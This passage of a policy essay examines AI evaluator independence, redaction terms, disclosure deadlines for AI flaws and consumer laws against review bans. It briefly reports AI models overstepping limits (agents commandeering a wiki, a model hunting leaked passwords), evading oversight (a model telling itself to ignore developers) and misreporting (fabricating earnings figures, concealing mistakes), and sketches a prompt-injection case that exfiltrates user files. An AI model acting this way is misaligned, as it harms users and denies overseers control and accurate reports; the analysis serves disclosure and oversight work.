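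The publication terms are also better. METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. The company can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, lists examples including customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it considers them justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content.

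Setting the categories in advance keeps Anthropic from inventing a new reason for secrecy after reading an unpleasant draft. But Anthropic still decides whether a passage fits a category, so it could interpret the categories broadly. The main check on this is METR's right to call a redaction unjustified, which is stronger than a right only to say that a redaction exists.

Anthropic says it keeps some evidence private because malicious people could misuse it and because some of it, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to see this evidence and give the public their reasoned conclusions.

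On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from it, a far wider right than the one the company had described three weeks earlier. If the assessment came from the risk assessment exercise that METR lists as running from August to October, the parties probably agreed its terms before Anthropic announced the new programme.

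METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it had redacted most of the key evidence to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR responded with a table showing which important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe even in general terms without revealing the information Anthropic wanted to protect.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is partly about safety: if AI is making AI research dangerously fast, publishing exactly how could make the problem worse by helping competitors do the same. The argument is also very convenient for a company that wants to stay ahead. Both motives would lead to the same redactions, so a reader cannot tell them apart from the published text, though an evaluator who has seen the hidden passages might be able to.

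The loss to readers was greater because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about it. Readers could have trusted METR to copy a simple measurement correctly, but here they had to trust its judgement on a matter where competent people might have disagreed. Other research groups could not use the same evidence to argue for a more or less worrying conclusion.

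Still, NPR says the report raised concern about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful models without human help, and links to calls for new regulation. An evaluator can evidently influence public debate with a credible conclusion and a list of what is missing. In the accompanying review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR was able to describe every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

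METR had used a different arrangement earlier in the year for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, each company approved the non-public information that METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. This procedure lets a company withhold non-public facts but gives it no obvious opportunity to soften the public report's wording.

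### How the arrangements compare

The table compares the terms with the expectations in OpenAI's September principles, Apollo's position on embedded evaluation, and AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for minimum operating conditions. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its pilot.

| Part of independence | Standard | OpenAI's pilots | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of question | OpenAI's principles: four areas, which assessors divide by expertise | Agreed subjects; METR sets its own priorities within one training run | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices |
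| Access to evidence | Apollo: the same access as an employee | Selected models and records; approved contacts for Apollo | Tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk teams |
| Wording of conclusions | OpenAI's principles: assessors reach their own | Transluce controls its text; OpenAI cannot ask Apollo for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable | Anthropic has no veto |
| Publication of evidence | OpenAI's principles: developers may request redactions | Redaction of confidential material; attestation for Apollo's interviews; no results on internal-only models from Transluce | Redaction in preset categories, but of any non-public information in the November assessment |
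| Timing | OpenAI's principles: time to fix problems first | Disclosure periods; OpenAI sees Transluce's report in advance | METR published its October assessment on 5 November |
| Right to describe the limits | Apollo: meta-transparency; AEF-1: the standard Transluce uses to document its conditions | Apollo and Transluce may explain how restrictions affected their conclusions | METR may describe redactions and, under the October terms, say whether they were justified |

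OpenAI's pilots largely meet its own principles, which already allowed for redactions and delay, but the pilots fall well short of the access Apollo wanted. A shared standard such as AEF-1 could make these differences easier to see. At present, one evaluator may call its access "deep" and another "privileged", and a reader has to read both announcements to learn that only one of the evaluators could speak freely to staff.

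An unredacted report would let other researchers criticise an evaluator's reasoning, but they would need their own access to the model to repeat its tests. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has pointed out that repeating a test may require a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. No outsider has the weights of an unreleased Anthropic or OpenAI model.

Anthropic compares its programme to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks, but the comparison overstates how independent its evaluators are. A bank examiner works for a regulator with legal powers, and the bank cannot remove the examiner for writing a harsh report. Anthropic invited METR and could decline to invite it again. Contract terms can protect METR's current report, but they do little to secure it a future invitation.

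Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, and Transluce takes none for its pilot. Both still rely on the companies for resources that would be hard to buy elsewhere. OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs and provides its devices and workspace. METR uses access and free model use from several developers for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. An evaluator that lost this access would lose much of its ability to do the work. This doesn't mean that either organisation will soften its findings, and METR has published several that were unfavourable to its hosts.

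Public funding could reduce that dependence, and a legal right of entry could reduce it further. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic hopes to propose, by 15 December, ways for governments to help embedded evaluators. The proposals would cover who pays the evaluators, what they can see and how they stay independent.

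## Comparison with the disclosure of software vulnerabilities

Software companies argued with outsiders about secrecy long before chatbots existed. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, for instance to read someone's files. Most of the security field now practises coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately to the company that makes the software and publishes it after a fix or an agreed period. AI companies use the same vocabulary in their bounties and policies, but they often omit the deadline after which the finder may publish.

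### How deadlines became normal

Supporters of full disclosure thought a finder should publish everything immediately, so that users could protect themselves and embarrassment would push the vendor to act. Their opponents wanted finders to stay quiet until a fix was ready, because publication also teaches attackers. In 2000, according to an article carried by Information Security News, some well-known bug hunters gave companies only a few hours' notice, while many others worked quietly with the vendor and announced the patch. However, if finders stayed quiet, a vendor in no hurry could leave its customers exposed for years.

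CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes vulnerability reports from finders to vendors, used to keep unfixed flaws to itself. CERT/CC (2000) announced that from 9 October it would publish vulnerabilities 45 days after they were reported, whether or not a patch existed. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets the same period. It warns that announcing a flaw nobody is exploiting may endanger the public, but adds that researchers who have no responsible channel often feel they have to publish to make the vendor act. CERT/CC publishes sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the repair means changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. It negotiates dates with vendors, but makes the final decision itself and may decline to publish a report.

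Two international standards describe the vendor's side of the process. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how a vendor receives reports and publishes advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers how it investigates and repairs the flaw internally. Neither specifies a number of days, so finders and coordinators set the deadlines. Governments have since made parts of the practice compulsory. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI, notes that the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to adopt a coordinated disclosure process. It also cites earlier research in which disclosure by outsiders led vendors to release patches much faster.

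Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, sets the best-known disclosure deadline. From 2021 it gave vendors 90 days to repair a flaw, plus 30 days for users to install the patch. It dropped the extra 30 days on 13 November 2026. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) explains that the team now publishes a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has patched it. The period will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Project Zero will publish earlier if the vendor asks or if the details are already public, and flaws under active attack follow a separate Google policy. It rarely grants more time, but it did so for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors.

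AI is the main reason for the change. Attackers can use it to find the same bug independently or to work out almost immediately what a new patch repaired, so keeping a flaw secret protects users for less time than it used to. Project Zero also finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. It no longer has time to negotiate with vendors over whether each one counts as fixed, so under the new rule that question doesn't affect the disclosure date. The team is shortening the period gradually because vendors warned that some of them would give up on a deadline they could not meet.

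The most important point for a comparison with AI contracts is that the finder controls the publication date by default. Once the disclosure period ends, the finder may publish whether or not the vendor agrees. A vendor that wants more time has to persuade the finder, who has usually signed no agreement. To keep this control, the security firm VulnCheck allows vendors 120 days with no extensions under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, and it refuses to join any programme that prohibits public disclosure. An AI evaluator could adopt the same policy, but it would then have trouble getting access to unreleased models.

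### One flaw under three sets of terms

Suppose three people separately discover that a hidden sentence on a web page makes an AI assistant send the user's private files to a stranger. All three report it to the developer on 14 December 2026. The first is an independent researcher who follows a 90-day rule and has signed no secrecy agreement. The second has joined a bounty whose NDA has no end date, and the third works for an evaluator whose contract requires written approval before publication. On 20 January the developer blocks the sentence, but a reworded version still works.

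| Date | Researcher with a 90-day rule | Bounty participant under an NDA | Evaluator who needs approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 December 2026 | Reports the flaw and says she will publish on 14 March | Reports the flaw | Reports the flaw and asks to publish |
| 20 January 2027 | Warns that rewording defeats the fix; her date stands | Must stay silent | Must stay silent unless the developer approves |
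| 14 March 2027 | May publish without consent | Must stay silent | Must stay silent unless the developer approves |
| 14 December 2027 | Users have had nine months' warning | May discuss only what others have made public | May discuss only what others have made public, unless the developer approves |

The researcher's March deadline already affects the developer in January, when it must either work on a better repair or explain to its customers eight weeks later why the assistant still leaks their files. Neither of the other two finders can put the developer in that position. If the developer ignores its email, the researcher still publishes on schedule, but the evaluator cannot publish at all.

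Once the researcher's article is published, the bounty participant and the evaluator can usually discuss what it discloses, because NDAs commonly stop covering information that others have made public. They would still have to keep any additional findings secret, such as a measurement by the evaluator that the attack succeeds in 40 attempts out of 100. If the researcher had never noticed the flaw, the public might know nothing about it a year later.

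Publishing on 14 March could help attackers, because they can read the article too and the reworded sentence still works. To reduce the danger, the researcher could describe the leak and advise users to disconnect their private files, but withhold the exact wording. A deadline gives her the right to publish, but she can still decide which details to include.

### Four differences between a model's flaws and a bug

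A programmer can usually correct a faulty line of code, but a developer may not know how to make a model stop misbehaving. OpenAI relied on this difference when it excluded jailbreaks from its first bug bounty in 2023. TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd* quotes the company's explanation that safety issues in models "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". A disclosure deadline works partly by pressing the vendor to act quickly, which may not help if nobody knows how to fix the problem. That is an argument for keeping a working jailbreak secret for longer than 90 days.

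But users also need to hear about the problem sooner if no patch is coming, because they can only protect themselves by changing what they do. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, objected to the secrecy rule in OpenAI's bounty for a similar reason. She told TechTarget that flaws OpenAI chose not to fix could remain a significant risk and that the public should know about them. A promise to stay silent "until it is fixed" is especially bad when no patch is coming, because it could last forever. Project Zero's new rule avoids this problem by counting days from the report.

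A flaw such as a jailbreak may also work on other companies' models, and reporting it to only one developer then leaves the others exposed. This is a strong reason for wider notice. The other developers should hear about it privately and early, and the public may have to wait a little longer for the details while the slowest developer prepares a defence. CERT/CC already handles software flaws this way. Before publication, it informs trusted vendors who can contribute to a solution, often including some whose products are not vulnerable.

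Competition makes it harder for AI companies to share vulnerability reports with each other. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass the reports they receive on to rivals. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* argues that developers need a process for telling each other about significant risks and the measures that reduce them. In its bounty for ordinary security bugs, Anthropic also promises never to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws to other organisations. OpenAI's published summary of its biology bounty contains no such promise.

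Flaws that appear only sometimes are hard to prove. Suppose the assistant leaks files in 4 attempts out of 100. If each attempt is independent, a developer who tries ten times has about a two-in-three chance of seeing no leak (0.96 multiplied by itself ten times is 0.66). With a hundred attempts, the chance of missing it falls below 2 per cent. A finder should therefore measure the rate before going public. This justifies a short delay, but not a long silence once the finder has the numbers. Telling more people would help, because they could run their own trials and correct the rate if the finder had got it wrong.

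Evidence of a flaw can also disappear. Users often cannot see which version of a hosted product they are using, and Longpre and colleagues point out that an issue may be impossible to reproduce after the company changes something. The company could then sincerely say that it cannot find the flaw.

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models find in other people's software (Anthropic, 2026). For each flaw, it posts a hash, a short string computed from the full description. Nobody can recover the description from the hash, but changing even one letter of the description would produce a different hash. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can check that they match the hash. An outside tester could similarly post a hash of a report on a chatbot on the day she sends it to the developer. The hash would prove that she had written the report by then, though not that the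 report was correct. A tester under a strict NDA might need permission even to post the hash.

The comparison with software is weakest when the finding is a dangerous capability rather than a malfunction. A model that can explain how to grow a dangerous virus may be drawing on the same knowledge that makes it useful to a vaccine researcher. The developer can only filter the answers, restrict who uses the model or retrain it. The instructions should stay secret for as long as they are dangerous, so a 90-day disclosure deadline would be a poor rule for them. But health authorities may need to know that the capability exists so they can prepare for it, and other developers should check whether their next models have it too.

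Telling the public about a flaw is risky because a malicious person may learn from the announcement which model to try. The risk is lowest before release, when outsiders cannot use the model, yet that is also when evaluators' contracts restrict them most.

Google and Anthropic both use software bugs to argue that AI has shortened the time for which secrecy is useful. That argument may not apply equally to all these cases. A simple jailbreak is probably easy to rediscover, but a single prompt that defeats every biological safeguard might be much harder to find, so keeping it secret could protect people for longer. That would support a later disclosure deadline for such prompts, with the company entitled to request an extension, but not a permanent NDA.

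### A shared system for reporting AI flaws

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed that AI developers adopt many of the practices used in software security. It recommended a standard form for flaw reports and rules of conduct for the people who submit them. Developers would open disclosure programmes that accept far more than security bugs and give researchers legal protection. A shared system would pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect.

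Their definition of a flaw is broad, covering any conditions or behaviour that allow a violation of a written or implied policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. The chatbot's lethal dosing schedule would qualify, although no attacker was involved and an ordinary security bounty would reject it.

FLARE-AI is an attempt to build a shared system for reporting AI flaws. Its designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and compared 12 existing reporting channels. Nine of the channels allowed public disclosure, eight coordinated with other organisations, and only three allowed anonymous reports. Their forms ranged from 7 fields, in OpenAI's security bounty, to 53. Many of the AI researchers the designers spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

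A person using FLARE-AI first says whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, FLARE-AI directs her to the proper authorities, because even sending the evidence could be illegal. Otherwise she fills in a form with up to 30 fields, 6 of them required. The software turns her answers into a standard file and suggests recipients. She can keep the file or send it to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and public databases. By default FLARE-AI stores no copy.

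FLARE-AI would save a great deal of work for someone who has found a jailbreak that affects five companies. Its designers tested prototypes with security researchers, who used them to report real flaws, but the designers have not yet measured whether the system leads people to report more or helps companies respond faster. FLARE-AI also sets no publication deadline, and a person who has signed an NDA would still breach that agreement by sending the report to a rival company.

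### When OpenAI and Anthropic find other people's flaws

OpenAI and Anthropic are software vendors, and their models now also find vulnerabilities in other organisations' software on a large scale. Each company has one policy for those discoveries and another for outsiders who find security bugs in its own systems.

| Company | Flaws it finds in other people's software | Security flaws outsiders find in its systems |
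|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Publishes after 30 days if the flaw is serious and 45 days if not, for reports made from 1 January 2027; 90 days until then | Finder must wait for Anthropic's written confirmation; no end date |
| OpenAI | Sets no deadline and usually waits for consent, but may publish without it | Finder should not publicise details during the repair, then agrees a date with OpenAI; no end date |

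Anthropic has moved furthest towards setting strict deadlines for others. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a vendor that is making progress may get 14 extra days, and a flaw under active attack has a target of 7 days. Once a patch exists, Anthropic generally waits 30 days before publishing the full technical details. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that the periods are shorter because models can help write patches and because a bug that one model finds is increasingly likely to be found by another.

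In the same announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not published some serious flaws within its own 90-day limit. It is giving the software's maintainers another 30 days and will then publish the reports. The scale of the work helps explain the lapse. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of them, about one in eight. It sent many of the reports without an independent check, so some may be false alarms. Even so, strictly enforcing the deadline would probably make a large number of unrepaired flaws public, as critics of deadlines have long feared.

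An outsider who finds a security bug in Anthropic's systems has no such deadline to rely on. In its bounty rules of May 2026, Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to disclose their discoveries and asks them to coordinate the timing. But it also asks them not to reveal even the existence of a flaw to anyone until they have Anthropic's written confirmation. In the rules, Anthropic promises a prompt investigation but does not say what happens if the confirmation never arrives. It refers researchers to the general disclosure guidelines of HackerOne, which hosts the bounty.

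OpenAI is more lenient with other vendors. Its *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that the company left its timelines open-ended because it expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which could take longer to fix properly. Google and Anthropic have since drawn the opposite conclusion from the same progress in AI. They may be right about the danger of delay, and OpenAI about the burden on maintainers, many of whom are volunteers.

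However, OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) lets the company publish without a vendor's consent if the vendor has not acted with appropriate diligence, or if disclosure is essential to protect the public interest. The rules for outsiders who find security flaws in OpenAI's own products give them no such right. OpenAI (2025) asks them not to share details while it works on a fix and promises to arrange a disclosure date with them afterwards. Another OpenAI page requires people who report security incidents to share the information "unconditionally". This is probably meant to prevent extortion, but a cautious finder might wonder whether it also rules out attaching a deadline to a report.

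OpenAI once came closer to the usual deadline. When it opened its bounty in 2023, participants needed authorisation before publishing, and the company aimed to give it within 90 days (SiliconANGLE, 2023). If OpenAI's staff missed that target, participants still had no right to publish without authorisation.

A flaw in a popular chatbot exposes a huge number of people, but so does a flaw in the operating systems and web servers in which the companies' models find bugs. The number of people exposed therefore does not justify the difference between the companies' two sets of rules. The usual case for a long delay before disclosure is weaker for an online service, because the company can protect every user at once by repairing its own servers, while a maker of ordinary software has to wait for its customers to install the patch.

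Flaws in online services can also leave less of a public record. Security researchers record known vulnerabilities in a public catalogue called CVE, which gives each one a number. OpenAI generally does not assign these numbers to flaws on its own servers, so it could repair one without it entering the catalogue. If the finder is still waiting to agree on a disclosure date, customers may never hear that the flaw existed.

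Even these rules mostly concern conventional security. Anthropic's bounty and OpenAI's CVE policy both exclude jailbreaks and other faults in a model's output, and direct people to separate channels. A user who finds that a chatbot gives lethal medical advice therefore cannot rely on the promises in either document.

### OpenAI's deadlines for its own incidents

In September 2026 OpenAI set itself deadlines for disclosing a different kind of problem, misbehaviour that its staff discover in its own models. It was under pressure at the time, as Nolan (2026) had reported on 7 September in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the company stayed quiet for weeks after a swarm of its agents took over the wiki and used it as a message board.

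Nine days later, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and announced a procedure for future ones. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the procedure. Any employee may flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams review it. OpenAI aims to report a case publicly within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, generally those involving other organisations, will take longer, and the article gives no limit for them. OpenAI may publish a first notice before it has finished investigating, but security, legal duties or responsible disclosure can delay the details. Employees who disagree with a decision to withhold a case can appeal to senior leadership.

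These targets are much shorter than the usual deadlines for software flaws that nobody is exploiting yet, and the six incidents suggest why OpenAI needed them. The earliest dated from the previous October, about eleven months before the public heard of it. In one case, OpenAI found 27 summaries in which an unreleased model had instructed itself to ignore messages from its developers. In another, a model looked for leaked passwords to online services, failed to get the data it needed and made up a company's earnings figures.

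Reports like these rarely help an attacker, so they are easier to publish quickly than reports of jailbreaks. But OpenAI classifies each case itself and can put difficult ones on the track without a time limit. Nobody outside the company gets the right to publish if OpenAI misses a target. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no explicit disclosure standards.

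The procedure also contrasts with the contracts OpenAI has published for outside evaluators. During training of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's staff found models trying to conceal mistakes and invent missing data. An employee who finds something similar today can start a process that may make it public within 12 business days. Under the supplier contract, an evaluator who found it in an unreleased checkpoint would need written permission to disclose it, and OpenAI has no deadline for giving that permission. OpenAI could remove the difference by letting evaluators flag cases too, and by allowing them to publish a short notice if it misses its own target.

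## Consumer protection law and clauses that forbid criticism

American, European and British law can each void a contract clause that stops a customer from criticising a product, even if the customer agreed to it. These laws, which legislators did not write with AI in mind, help a chatbot's subscribers far more than its paid testers.

### The Consumer Review Fairness Act

The U.S. *Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016* voided standard contract clauses that keep customers from publishing reviews. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, notes in its comment *The Consumer Review Fairness Act Is an Win for Free Speech Online* that both houses of Congress passed the act unanimously. It cites the Union Street Guest House, which tried to fine guests for bad reviews, as an example.

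The Act covers only "form contracts", meaning contracts with standardised terms that a business uses when selling or leasing goods or services and imposes on an individual who has no meaningful opportunity to negotiate. Terms of service that a subscriber accepts by clicking a button easily fit this definition. It is less certain that the Act covers free accounts, because the user buys nothing, though a company that offers the same terms to free and paying users is arguably using them to sell subscriptions.

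The Act protects a "covered communication", meaning a written, oral or pictorial review, performance assessment or similar analysis by an individual who is a party to the contract. A screenshot of the lethal dosing schedule would qualify, as would a table showing how often the schedule appeared in a hundred attempts. The term also covers reviews of the company's conduct, so a user could report that the company ignored her emails for a month.

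The Act voids form contract terms that prohibit or restrict covered communications, impose a penalty or fee for them, or require customers to transfer the intellectual property rights in their reviews or feedback. A company may still take a non-exclusive licence. The ban on transfers addresses a tactic that EFF describes, in which a business claims the copyright in a customer's review and then demands that websites remove it. AWS's claim to own its customers' observations about previews looks similar to such a transfer, but most of those customers are businesses and the Act protects individuals.

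A forbidden provision is void from the start, and merely offering a form contract that contains one is unlawful. A company therefore can't defend a ban on reviews by saying it never enforced the ban.

A provision may also be void even if it doesn't mention reviews. OpenAI's sharing policy, which forbids users from sharing content "that may offend others", is a possible example, because quoting an offensive answer can be part of a fair assessment of the product. The Act lets contracts prohibit content that is harassing, obscene or clearly misleading, among other things, but the word "offend" covers more than the Act's list.

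### Confidential information and enforcement

The most important exception for AI companies covers trade secrets and commercial or financial information "obtained from a person and considered privileged or confidential". Congress did not specify who must consider the information confidential. If the company's own opinion were enough, the company could hide any embarrassing fault by labelling it a secret.

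The US Freedom of Information Act has an exemption in nearly the same words. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that this exemption covers information that a business customarily and actually keeps private, at least if the government promised to keep it private too. If a court adopted that approach, test results from an unreleased model would probably count as confidential, but an answer that anyone could get from a chatbot would not.

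The Act also makes an exception for viruses and other "potentially damaging computer code, processes, programs, applications, or files". A company might argue that this includes a working jailbreak. A jailbreak is usually ordinary language rather than code, but "processes" is loose enough to make the argument possible. Defamation law still applies, so a user who falsely claimed that a product gave a lethal answer could be sued.

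The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces the Act, as do state attorneys general and other state consumer protection officers. Customers cannot sue under the Act, but a customer sued by a company could argue that the clause is void. The FTC tells businesses that the Act protects honest opinions in any forum, including social media, and that online terms can contain forbidden clauses.

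The FTC has brought cases over very blunt clauses. *FTC Launches Two More Actions Under the Consumer Review Fairness Act*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, describes a complaint against Shore to Please Vacations, which made customers promise not to leave negative reviews and counted anything below five stars as negative. OpenAI's and Anthropic's consumer terms contain nothing nearly so explicit.

The FTC's December 2025 decision to set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service, suggests that it would want a clear violation before it took on an AI developer. It did so partly because it thought the order burdened innovation. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, notes that the White House's AI Action Plan had told the agency to review its past orders for such burdens. The Rytr decision is only indirect evidence, because the case did not concern clauses that silence customers. State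 attorneys general can act without waiting for the FTC, unless the FTC has already started a case against the same company over the same violation.

### California's section 1670.8

California has a similar law, often called the Yelp Law after the review website. Under section 1670.8, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a contract for consumer goods or services may not waive the consumer's right to make "any statement" about the seller or the product. The section also forbids threatening to enforce such a waiver or penalising a consumer for a protected statement. Unlike the federal Act, it has no exception for trade secrets.

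Consumers, the state attorney general and local prosecutors may sue under this law. The penalty is up to $2,500 for a first violation and up to $5,000 for each later one, plus up to $10,000 more if the violation was wilful, intentional or reckless.

In July 2026 two California appeal panels limited when a consumer can collect those penalties. Goldman (2026) describes the first case, *Moss v. GoDaddy*, in a post on his law blog titled *Appeals Court Shuts Down Bogus Private Enforcements of the ‘Yelp Law’*. The judges treated the ban on the clauses as a "shield" that makes a clause unenforceable, and the ban on threats and punishment as a "sword" that lets the consumer sue. That ruling does not bind other courts, but six days later another panel reached the same conclusion in a precedential case, *Arterberry v. Peet's*.

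Peet's, a coffee company, had barred customers from submitting content "intended to cause commercial harm" to its website. Goldman (2026) reports in *Another Court Shuts the Door on “Yelp Law” Drive-By Lawsuits* that the judges considered what would happen if every customer could claim a penalty for such a clause. A business with 10,000 online customers in California might owe $25 million for careless drafting, but no more than $5,000 for actually threatening a reviewer. The judges saw no sign that the legislature had wanted this result.

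Anthropic's ban on conduct that exposes it to "reputational harms" resembles the Peet's clause. After *Arterberry*, a Californian subscriber could not collect a penalty just because the clause exists. She would have a much stronger claim if Anthropic cited the clause when closing her account over a critical post. Goldman approves of the ruling but acknowledges that an unused clause might still discourage people from posting reviews. He adds that the attorney general can also enforce the law.

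Goldman's *Lawyer’s Fee Agreement Gagging Client Reviews Is Illegal* describes how the law firm LS Carlson sued a former client, Katie Sedgwick, over a harsh Yelp review. The firm's fee agreement forbade each side to disparage the other. In August 2026 an appeal court held that this clause violated section 1670.8. The firm must also pay Sedgwick's legal fees under a separate California law against lawsuits that punish people for speaking on public matters. That law may help a chatbot user sued by a large company more than the penalties under section 1670.8 would, because she would otherwise have to pay for her own defence.

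### Review bans and benchmark bans in software

Software companies tried to control published tests long before either law existed. *People of the State of New York v. Network Associates, Inc*, an opinion available on FindLaw, concerns the maker of McAfee antivirus software. In a notice on many of its disks and on its download page, the company told customers not to publish reviews or disclose benchmark results without its approval.

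In July 1999 the online magazine Network World Fusion compared six firewall programs, including one from Network Associates. The company had apparently refused permission. When its product did badly, it protested and quoted the notice. New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, investigated and then sued the company.

Spitzer won in January 2003, but on narrow grounds. The notice used the phrase "rules and regulations" for its restrictions, while the licence in the box contained none of them and had a clause describing it as the entire agreement. The judge, Marilyn Shafer, found that customers could reasonably think that a law or an outside authority forbade reviews. She banned the notice as deceptive and ordered the company to warn the attorney general 30 days before using any other language that restricted reviews. She did not decide that a plainly worded ban in the licence itself would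 have been illegal.

Shafer's reasoning could still be useful against AI companies. Spitzer only had to show that the notice was capable of deceiving customers, not that it had stopped anyone from publishing, which would be very hard to prove. A developer that told testers "safety regulations" prevented them from discussing a model, when only its own NDA did, would run the same legal risk as Network Associates.

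According to FindLaw's *N.Y. Case Calls Software License Speech Restrictions Into Question* (2003), vendors' main defence of such clauses is that asking for consent helps reviewers get the latest version. AI companies could make the same argument, since their models change often, but they could solve the problem without requiring consent. Network Associates' replacement notice, for example, only advised testers to contact the company first and check that they had the current version.

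Bans on publishing benchmarks are known as DeWitt clauses. Dyck (2002), in *DB Test Pioneer Makes History*, traces them to David DeWitt, who was an assistant professor at the University of Wisconsin in 1982. DeWitt published tests in which Oracle's database performed poorly, and Oracle responded by forbidding people to publish benchmarks of its products. According to Databricks' *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (2021), most database vendors copied the clause, and as a result many published comparisons do not name the systems tested. A comparison of chatbots that left out their names would be of little use to patients, who need to know whether the chatbot they use recommends lethal doses.

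Databricks, which sells database software, dropped its DeWitt clause in 2021. Dicken writes in *Transparency in benchmarking*, a post for the database company PlanetScale, that many cloud vendors still restrict comparative tests.

The Consumer Review Fairness Act may have made some of these clauses illegal. Mitchell (2021), a lawyer, points out in the blog post *Specifically Regulating Standardized Contracting* that a benchmark is a performance assessment, so a DeWitt clause in a consumer licence could well be void. But he thinks a company can still negotiate one with a large customer and enforce it. On his reading, Congress stopped companies from using non-negotiable terms to take away people's right to review a product, but still allows people to sell that right.

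### The European and British tests of fairness

The European Union's directive on unfair terms applies a general test and has no special rule for reviews. A term that the consumer did not individually negotiate is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance in the two sides' rights and duties to the consumer's disadvantage (EUR-Lex, 2022). An unfair term does not bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract usually remains in force.

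The EU's Court of Justice explained what good faith means in *Aziz*, a 2013 case about a Spanish mortgage. A national court should ask whether a business that dealt fairly with the consumer could reasonably assume that she would have accepted the term in individual negotiations. Someone trying a secret preview might well agree to keep its features quiet for a few months, but she seems much less likely to agree never to warn anyone about an answer that could kill someone.

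Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015 uses almost the same test but also applies it to terms the consumer negotiated. Since April 2025, the regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, has been able to fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law without going to court first.

Under both the directive and the British Act, if a term is unclear, the reading that most favours the consumer prevails. This could help a private user accused of "unsolicited safety testing", because OpenAI does not define the phrase.

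The EU directive protects only consumers, meaning people acting outside their trade, business or profession. British law also protects only consumers, but requires only that they act mainly outside it. A university researcher who subscribes to a chatbot to study it is probably not a consumer under either definition. The US federal Act does not require people to be acting outside their profession, so the same researcher could rely on it as long as she accepted the standard terms as an individual.

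### The medical case under consumer law

The table applies these laws to a clause that forbids someone to publish the chatbot's lethal dosing schedule.

| Who | US federal Act | California section 1670.8 | EU and British rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriber | Protected | Protected; may seek a penalty if the company threatens or punishes her | Protected if the clause is unfair and her use was private |
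| Unpaid preview tester | Uncertain | Uncertain, because she may have bought nothing | As for the subscriber |
| Business customer | Probably not protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| Contractor | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

Whether the federal Act covers the preview tester depends on how she got access. If she switched on a beta feature in her paid subscription, she is a customer and the Act should apply. If the company picked her for a free private trial and gave her an NDA, it could argue that it was not selling her anything. She could reply that the trial helps the company sell the finished product.

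Even if she won that argument, the company could say that an unreleased model's answers are confidential commercial information. This point is fairly strong before release, but weak afterward if the public version gives the same lethal advice, because anyone can then obtain it.

A bug-bounty participant may be less protected than an unpaid tester. If someone works for weeks in the hope of a $50,000 reward, the company could call them an independent contractor, a term the Act does not define.

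A hospital that buys a chatbot for its wards is not an individual, and *The Consumer Review Fairness Act May Require Changes to Your Online Terms*, by the law firm ZwillGen, concludes that the Act probably does not cover contracts between businesses. Mitchell is less sure that such contracts are excluded. A pharmacist who runs a shop alone and accepts the standard business terms in her own name could plausibly claim protection.

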